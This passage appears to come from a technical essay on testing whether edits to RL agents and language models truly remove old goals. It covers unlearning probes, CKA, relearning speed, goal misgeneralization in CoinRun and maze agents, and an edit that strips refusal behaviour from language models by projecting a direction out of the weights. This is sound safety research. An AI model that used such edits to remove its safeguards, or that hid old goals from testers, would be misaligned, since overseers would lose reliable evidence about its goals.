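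The reply also holds only if nobody trains the agent again. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still learn at very different speeds. For example, a tiny network could output *uvx*, where *x* is 1 if a red box is present, *v* is how strongly the network detects the box, and *u* is how strongly the detection moves the agent toward it. Suppose two such networks both have *u* = 0, but *v* is 3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both always output 0, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart before further training. If gradient descent then trains each to output 3 when *x* = 1, using the loss ½(*uv* − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises *u* by 0.1 × 3 × *v*. The first network's output rises to 2.7 and the second's to 0.003.

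A single building where the edited agent goes for the red box and the reference agents don't would refute the claim that they match. Looking inside the network can help testers find such a building. A tester who noticed that the red score rises with every red box would try a building with two. Testers can also change the surviving representation directly, for example by strengthening the red score, and see whether the agent's actions change. The defender's reply becomes convincing if the actions stay the same across a wide range of situations and further training brings back the old behaviour no faster than it would in a reference agent.

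### Looking for the old representation

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in machine unlearning, using image classifiers made to forget whole classes, such as "airplane". The researchers froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten class. If this *linear probe* recognises the class, the frozen part of the network still distinguishes it from the others. They ran the same probe on a network retrained from scratch without the class.

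These are the accuracies on the forgotten class when the networks had to forget only one. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet:

| Network | Own output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
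| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |

On CIFAR-10, all four unlearning methods match the retrained network's output, but two of them leave the forgotten class almost as easy to recognise from the network's internals as it was in the original network. The other two make the class harder to recognise than it is in the retrained network. On CIFAR-100 all four make it harder to recognise than retraining does, and on Tiny-ImageNet all four leave it easier to recognise. When several classes have to be forgotten at once, all four methods leave them easier to recognise than retraining does on every dataset. Methods that match on outputs therefore often fail to match on internals, though less consistently than the word "illusion" suggests.

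Without the retrained network for comparison, 67.1% would look like a clear failure to forget. A network that has never seen an airplane can still learn features from the remaining classes that separate airplanes from other things. Similarly, an agent trained for blue boxes may encode where the red ones are so that it can walk around them. Finding the red box's location encoded in an edited agent is therefore evidence of a leftover from its original training only if the reference agents encode that location less well.

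Gao and colleagues also explain how outputs can match while features differ. The last layer has a vector of weights for each class, and unlearning mostly turned the forgotten class's vector away from that class's average features. Applying NegGrad+ to the last layer alone reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0%, with 93.1% on the rest. That network kept the original's features because its earlier layers did not change. Likewise, if developers edited only an agent's last layer, its earlier layers would be the same as the unedited agent's, however closely its actions matched the reference.

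One of the remedies they tried reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. They count a score below the retrained network's as an improvement, which makes sense if the aim is to remove information. But 31.2% is much further from the retrained network's score than NegGrad+'s 67.1%.

### Comparing whole representations

A probe looks for one piece of information. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. For each network, take the activations for every input, subtract their average, and multiply the activations for each pair of inputs together to get a single number (their dot product). This number is high when the network treats the two inputs alike. If *K* is the resulting table for one network and *L* is the table for the other, the simplest version of CKA is

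CKA = Σ *K_ij* *L_ij* / √(Σ *K_ij*² · Σ *L_ij*²)

It runs from 0 to 1. It compares only the tables, so it works even if the individual activations in the two networks encode different things.

For example, four buildings could cover every combination of the red box in the east or west and the blue box in the east or west. One network has a single activation that is +1 when the red box is in the east and −1 when it is in the west. A second network has the same kind of activation for the blue box, and the CKA between the two is 0. A third network has both activations, and its CKA with either of the others is 16/√(16 × 32), or about 0.71. If the first network were the unedited agent and the second the reference, an edited agent that encoded both boxes' positions would be equally similar to each by CKA.

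Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 100 of which the networks had to forget. Two methods came very close to the retrained network's accuracy. One was DUCK, and the other was pseudo-labelling, which trains the network to give each forgotten image its most likely remaining label. CKA gives a very different picture:

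| Network | Average accuracy gap to the retrained network | CKA with the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 points | 89.8% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.6 points | 91.6% |
| DUCK | 1.1 points | 90.7% |

The CKA values are for Office-Home, a separate collection of pictures of everyday objects. Measured by accuracy, the recovery scores are 0.96 for pseudo-labelling and 0.97 for DUCK. They fall to 0.18 and 0.09 when distance is defined as 100% minus CKA, and on two other picture collections they lie between 0.06 and 0.17. Both methods matched the retrained network on outputs but moved the representation only a little toward that network's.

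It's less clear that methods such as pseudo-labelling failed, because networks retrained with different seeds also differ internally, and these recovery scores don't correct for that difference. If two such retrained networks had a CKA of 92%, the corrected score for pseudo-labelling would be 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82.

Kim and colleagues also found that every unlearned network was more similar to the original than to the retrained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unlearned networks started from the original's weights and the retrained one didn't. For the same reason, an edited agent will usually resemble the unedited agent internally, even if the edit worked. A large distance from the original isn't a good sign in itself either. Three methods had a CKA of about 10% or less with the retrained network because they had ruined the representation, and their accuracy on the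 classes they were meant to keep fell below 20%.

The original and retrained networks were about 90% similar, so a change was hard to detect. To make the two networks differ more, Kim and colleagues chose forgotten classes that resembled the pictures used in the comparison. As they raised the number of these classes from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK continued to match the retrained network's accuracy, but their representation scores fell. An equivalent test for agents would compare activations in buildings where the old and new goals conflict.

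### Training the agent on its old goal again

If an edited agent relearns the old goal much faster than a reference agent learns it, some of what the edited agent had learned about that goal survived the edit. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a version of this test that bears on the defender's reply. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English model in the same way.

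All three behaved almost identically. The researchers then trained each on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The model that had previously learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialised imitator learned it much more slowly, at about the same speed as the English model. The same thing happened with models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

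Near-zero KL still allows small differences in behaviour, which could explain the fast relearning. The control makes this unlikely, because the randomly initialised imitator also had near-zero KL and didn't relearn quickly. The cause is most likely in the weights. Matching behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that two models will respond alike to further training, even when the match is about as close as training can make it.

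Relearning speed should be compared with that of a network that never saw the class, because networks can often learn a new class easily. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to restore a forgotten class without any real images. They generated random feature vectors, labelled the ones the classifier was least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrained only the last layer. They then measured how much accuracy came back, which is related to relearning speed but not the same. On CIFAR-10, even networks retrained without ever seeing the class reached an average accuracy of 32.7% on it. Networks unlearned with a method called Bad Teacher reached 96.2%, so they had clearly kept something about the class. Networks unlearned with another method, SCRUB, reached 33.2%, almost the same as the retrained networks.

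The paper's summary score makes SCRUB look worse than the averages do. For each of ten forgotten classes, SCRUB gets a score that combines recovery of that class with accuracy on the others, minus the retrained network's score for the same class. The summary score is the largest of these ten differences, which is +0.12 for SCRUB. But the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the average difference is zero, so the averages are the better guide.

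The choice of training data also affects the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that language models recovered forgotten material more easily after training on text with similar sentence structure than on text about the same topic. Testers who tried only one kind of data could therefore miss leftover material. Lee and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reporting the learning rate at which each model relearned the most.

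### When the behaviour returns but the edit remains

Testers might hope to skip the retraining and just check that the edit is still in the weights. Glass and colleagues show why this isn't enough. They edited five language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so that the models would stop refusing harmful requests. The edit finds a direction *d* in the activations associated with refusal and removes some or all of it from the weights *W* that write to them. In the full version,

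*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals, and measured how much of the edit's effect survived:

preservation = (*R*_unedited − *R*_fine-tuned) / (*R*_unedited − *R*_edited)

where *R* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A second measure, the *vector recovery ratio*, tracks the weights instead:

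ρ = (‖*d*ᵀ*W*_fine-tuned‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*_edited‖) / (‖*d*ᵀ*W*_unedited‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*_edited‖)

It is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if fine-tuning has fully restored the weights' strength along *d*.

The edit reduced the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. Average preservation was only 0.31, but ρ averaged 0.010, so most of the behaviour had returned while almost all of the edit was still in place. The models must have been refusing through a different mechanism, though Glass and colleagues didn't trace it. Reinforcement learning on different data left the refusal rate at 7%. A second edit, which shortened the models' answers, had an average preservation of 0.73 after the ordinary fine-tuning.

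The experiment doesn't show that the edited models had kept a hidden tendency to refuse, although the small share of refusals in the training data makes this plausible. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the edited models with ones that had acquired the same behaviour through training. Those models might have started refusing again just as quickly.

### What fast relearning would mean for an edited agent

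Suppose a reference agent trained from scratch to collect blue boxes takes 4 million steps to learn to collect red ones, and the edited agent takes 200,000. If that gap is far larger than the spread between reference agents, the edited agent has kept something from its old training. That could be a good detector for red boxes rather than an active goal. The detector may no longer affect the agent's actions, as in the tiny network with *v* = 3 and *u* = 0.

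Ordinary retraining can also leave a model able to relearn its old behaviour quickly. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even after being fine-tuned to match the English model. A fine-tuned reference agent would probably relearn the old red-box goal quickly too. Developers who claim that an edit has permanently removed the old goal should therefore compare the edited agent's relearning speed with that of an agent trained from scratch on the new objective.

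As another control, based on the randomly initialised imitator, testers could train a new network to copy the edited agent's action probabilities. The copy would behave nearly the same but have none of the old weights. If the edited agent learned to collect red boxes faster than the copy did, the testers could attribute the difference to what the edit had left in the network. A full copy takes a lot of training, but Lee and colleagues found a version that needs less. They started from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

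The most worrying result would be for the old behaviour to return during training that doesn't reward it. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study in which image classifiers recovered forgotten examples after training only on the data they were supposed to keep. Testers could run a similar test by training the edited agent and its references to open doors in buildings without boxes. If the edited agent then went back to collecting red boxes and the references didn't, its developers could no longer say that the old goal made no practical difference.

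## When the retrained agent is a poor standard

An edit can succeed and still fail the test. Suppose developers reward the reference agent only for reaching the blue box, but it learns to do something else. An edited agent that does seek the blue box will behave differently from the reference agent, and the testers will wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

### References that learned another goal

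In Langosco and colleagues' experiments with the platform game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of going for the coin. If testers used one of these agents as the reference for "get the coin", an edited agent that did go for the coin would fail the comparison.

Another of their games rewards an agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An edited agent that ignored the surplus keys would serve the written objective better, but it would differ from this reference agent.

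An edited agent has outperformed an agent trained on the objective. Mini and colleagues edited a maze agent that had been trained to reach cheese, so the original agent can serve as the reference for that objective. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes setting one channel near the end of the agent's network to zero. High values in this channel made the agent go up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the edited agent found the cheese 52% of the time and the original agent 40%. Only one of the two found it in 19% of the mazes, so comparing outcomes would show a sizeable mismatch, but most of it would be improvement. The edit removed an upward push in mazes where going up rarely helps. It probably didn't give the agent a better goal, and it would presumably do harm if the cheese were at the top. Still, testers should report both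 agents' scores on the target objective, because a mismatch in which the edited agent scores higher is poor evidence that the edit failed.

Where the target appears in training strongly affects what a reference learns. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese in a top-right block of a different size, from a single square up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues found that the networks trained on the two smallest blocks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 area. For each of the other 13, they used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Cheese further from the top-right corner made success less likely for all 13, even the network trained on the 15-by-15 block. The mazes measure at most 25 by 25, so that network had seen cheese in a large part of many of them.

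CoinRun needed less variety. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Testers can't assume the amount of variety that worked in one environment will be enough in another.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. They call a goal such as "go to the corner" a *proxy* if it leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and following the proxy lowers the agent's return in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α ≤ ε (for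 example, if both are 0.01), such an agent can look fully trained. But if following the proxy lowers the return by more than 0.8 in 90% of the test levels, the same agent loses more than 0.72 on average in testing. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, but in CoinRun it sometimes does.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels with the highest *regret*, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent loses at most ε on any mix of levels. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly sampled levels but sometimes still produced agents that followed the proxy.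 The approach also requires a simulator that can generate the separating levels and a reward that is correct in them.

The drawback is that the reference no longer shares the edited agent's training method. That seems worth accepting when the claim is about goals, because a reference with the wrong goal is of little use even if its training matches closely. A simpler option is to keep the original algorithm and add many levels where the target conflicts with its likely proxies.

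### References that disagree with each other

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, but another training run might have produced a different preference.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In the original version, shrinking the agent's image had made the line invisible about half the time, so the researchers redrew the objects. They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several that navigated just as well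 had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The likely cause is how the image encodes colour. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. A green line looks just like the training line in the green channel but is missing from the red channel, where the gem is the only object in view. Against black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents picked the yellow gem over the red line, so channels explain much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. Another 100 agents, trained on a red line, which shows in only one channel, also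 split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected these agents to agree and don't know why they didn't.

Some behaviours are much rarer. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Disagreement like this can make the test nearly useless. Suppose half of a large group of references go for the colour first in 80% of episodes, and the other half go for the shape first in 80%. The total variation distance between two references is 0.6 if they come from different halves and 0 otherwise, so the seed spread is about 0.3. An edited agent that goes for the shape first in 80% of episodes is also 0.3 from the references on average, and one that picks at random is 0.3 from every reference. Both would look like ordinary references, even though the second has no preference.

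Testers should therefore look at the individual distances before averaging. If the references fall into distinct groups, the written objective or the training levels probably left some behaviour unspecified. For example, "Reach the yellow line" doesn't determine what to do when the only line is red. The developers can decide which behaviour they want, add levels that contain both objects, and train new references. If they don't mind which one the agent chooses, the edited agent only needs to match one of the groups.

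A handful of references may not reveal the disagreement. With an even split, five references will all fall on the same side one time in 16. With a split of 90 to 10, all five will belong to the majority 59% of the time.

### Fine-tuned references that keep the old goal

Starting each reference from the unedited agent reduces some of this variation, but the reference may then keep part of the old goal. Brown and Young (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents, each to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then fine-tuned copies of each agent on eight different objects, which gave another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it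 reached first, if any.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. The same pattern appeared across the fine-tuned agents. The earlier goal could also weaken the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

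Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises that sum to a fixed level, 1/τ. Leaving out a matrix that lets some features count more than others, the feature values *w* change as follows:

*w*_new = *w*_old + [(1/τ − φ·*w*_old) / ‖φ‖²] φ

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. With 1/τ = 4 and all values starting at zero, the model gives:

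| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Red cross in total | Earlier object in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

All three agents value the red cross equally, so they would behave the same way in mazes where it is the only object. If the earlier object is there too, the second agent is indifferent between them and the third prefers the earlier object. The second stage of training doesn't reduce the earlier object's value, because that object never appears in it.

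Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, partly because some features affect their preferences more than others. The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of the clear-cut pairs. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so the earlier stage evidently matters. Ignoring the order of the stages reduced accuracy only slightly, to 87.1%. Brown and Young used one seed for each sequence of training, so some differences between individual agents may come from the seed.

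An edited agent and a fine-tuned reference could therefore match in the red and blue box example because both kept the old goal. Both might go to a blue box when it is alone but to a red one when they see both. An edit that fully removed the old goal would make the edited agent differ from such a reference. To make the reference less likely to keep the old goal, testers can include red boxes in the fine-tuning buildings and give no reward for them. In Brown and Young's model, an unrewarded object adds a term to the update that lowers the value of the object's features. Testers can also compare the fine-tuned references with a few trained from scratch, in buildings that contain both boxes.

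Language models can also keep traces of earlier training after their behaviour scores return to normal. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models for up to 1,024 steps, then trained them in the opposite direction until their scores matched the base model's. In all tasks and for all three seeds, the models still gave the first stage's data a higher probability than the base model did. This difference was generally larger when the first stage was longer.

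Glass and colleagues' weight measurements suggest one way this could happen. Fine-tuning restored refusals without undoing the edit that had removed them. It changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but almost none of this change pointed back toward the original weights (average cosine similarity 0.07). Fine-tuning an agent toward a new goal might similarly leave the mechanism for the old one in place, though nobody has shown this for the agents here.

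### Failing at a goal or not having it

A reference can also have the right goal but be much better or worse at reaching it than the edited agent. The edited agent that left doors shut lacked a skill that its from-scratch reference had. The flying robots trained from scratch never learned to fly safely. Testers need to check whether either agent lacks the skill to reach its goal before they draw conclusions about goals from a mismatch.

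In Langosco and colleagues' example of a pure loss of capability, somebody changes the contrast of the game's image and the agent can no longer play properly. To separate this kind of failure from a wrong goal, they compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. One treats it as an agent heading for some square, averaged over all the squares it could be heading for. The other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules with no goal. These are the negative log-probabilities of each path, where a lower number means a better explanation:

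| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old place after it moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when its own starting place moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The agent that went to the wrong square was as clearly goal-directed as the successful ones. The same calculation also shows which square best explains its path. Testers could apply it to an edited agent, with the red box, the blue box and other places as candidate goals. But the method covers only goals on the testers' list, and Langosco and colleagues warn that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

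A cheaper method is to vary the object and the obstacle separately. Suppose the agents collect objects at these rates:

| Agent | Blue, open floor | Blue, behind a door | Red, open floor | Red, behind a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10% | 2% | 90% | 5% |
| Edited | 88% | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| Reference | 90% | 85% | 10% | 8% |

The edited agent fails at doors whatever the colour of the object behind them, and so did the unedited agent. Its mismatch with the retrained agent behind doors therefore comes from a missing skill. If the edited agent had opened doors for red objects but not for blue ones, that would have been evidence that the old goal had survived.

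Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately from preference by counting steps. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent acting at random took 96. An edited agent that reaches the wrong object in 5 steps probably has the wrong goal, whereas one that needs 80 may just be bad at navigating. They point out that averages can mislead, because an agent that solves most mazes and gets stuck in the rest could have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200, although they rarely saw this.

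An agent can also succeed without having the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent kept moving to the right, past the coin. Its small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To measure such accidents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made one of two objects invisible and found that an agent heading for the visible one stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference. A reference that succeeds by accident is no standard for the goal, so testers should run the same check on references as well as edited agents.

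### When retraining costs too much

Training enough reference agents to find these problems is practical only when the agents are small. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, a training run takes about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, so training 100 agents takes about 67 GPU hours instead of 4,000. They consider the same experiment infeasible for frontier models, and retraining such a model for every edit is also impractical.

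Developers can do less retraining by using the same references for edits that share an objective. For example, ten edits that target the blue box need only one set of blue-box references.

Tests on small models can show whether a type of edit tends to match retraining, which distance measures work, and how often references disagree. But results for language models vary too much for these tests to show that a particular edit to a large model worked. Cao and colleagues' vectors, for example, came fairly close to the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers in one case and far overshot it in another. Testers who want to extrapolate should at least try several sizes of the same model and check whether the distance to the reference changes steadily.

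For a very large model, an input reference is the most practical choice. It can replace a retrained model when the developers claim only that the edit has the same effect as an instruction, but it provides little evidence about what training on the new objective would have produced.

Researchers might eventually be able to predict a reference's behaviour without training it. Brown and Young's model does this for objects in mazes, and when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the fine-tuned agents much better than chance. But even when they fitted it to all their agents, the average total variation between predicted and actual choices was 0.20. This is as large as the equivalence margin in the earlier example with six edited agents, so the predictions are too rough to replace trained references.

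### Testing the reference's own goal

Testers usually infer a reference's goal from the reward it trained on and the behaviour they have seen. Both can be misleading, so the reference needs testing too.

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand end of the level, which could mean that its goal was to move right or to reach the wall there. To test this, they made the wall permeable. The agent kept going through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, so "move right" was the better description.

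The agent's *critic*, the second network that predicts future reward during training, instead gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. Testers who used a critic like this for the performance difference lemma would get bad values in any level where the coin had moved. Running the reference onward from each state is safer, as long as the testers score the results by the written objective.

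Brown and Young's pairs of objects are a good model for a broader test. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict most of its choices:

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(*B*) − score(*A*)))

The scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the clear-cut held-out pairs. Testers could score each reference in the same way and check that the target ranks first, that the old goal ranks low, and that near misses such as green boxes don't rank as high as blue ones. They should fix the pass mark before measuring any distance to the edited agent, because otherwise they could discard whichever references made the edit look bad. They should also report how many references failed, because a failure rate of four in ten, for example, would show that training on that objective doesn't reliably produce the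 goal.

If such tests can establish the reference's goal, testers can also run them directly on the edited agent to check for rival goals they have already thought of. This takes much less work than using a reference. A reference is still useful for judging how many mistakes a competent agent with the goal makes. It also lets testers compare the two agents' behaviour in thousands of situations where nobody has written down the correct action. A disagreement there may reveal that either agent has a rival goal the testers hadn't considered, and they can then design a test for it.

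The testers don't need yet another reference to judge the first one, because they can use the written objective. But even a reference that passes every test may have a different goal elsewhere. What they can conclude from the comparison depends on what they found when they tested the references:

| State of the references | The edited agent matches | The edited agent doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
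| Sound: competent, consistent across seeds, and with the target objective in every test | It behaves as if it had the target objective in the situations tested. | It lacks either the objective or a skill. Varying the obstacle and the object separately can show which. |
| Learned a proxy | Both may follow the proxy. | The edit may have worked. Score the edited agent on the target objective where the proxy and the target conflict. |
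| Disagree across seeds | Little, because an agent with no preference could also match. | Compare it with each group of references, or clarify the objective and train new ones. |
| Fine-tuned, and kept part of the old goal | Both may have kept it. | The edit may have removed more of the old goal than fine-tuning did. Test both agents where the goals conflict. |
| Less skilled than the edited agent | The edited agent may have lost skills. | Little about its goal. Train the references for longer. |
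| More skilled than the edited agent | The situations may not have required the extra skills. | Little about its goal until the testers repeat the comparison without the obstacles. |
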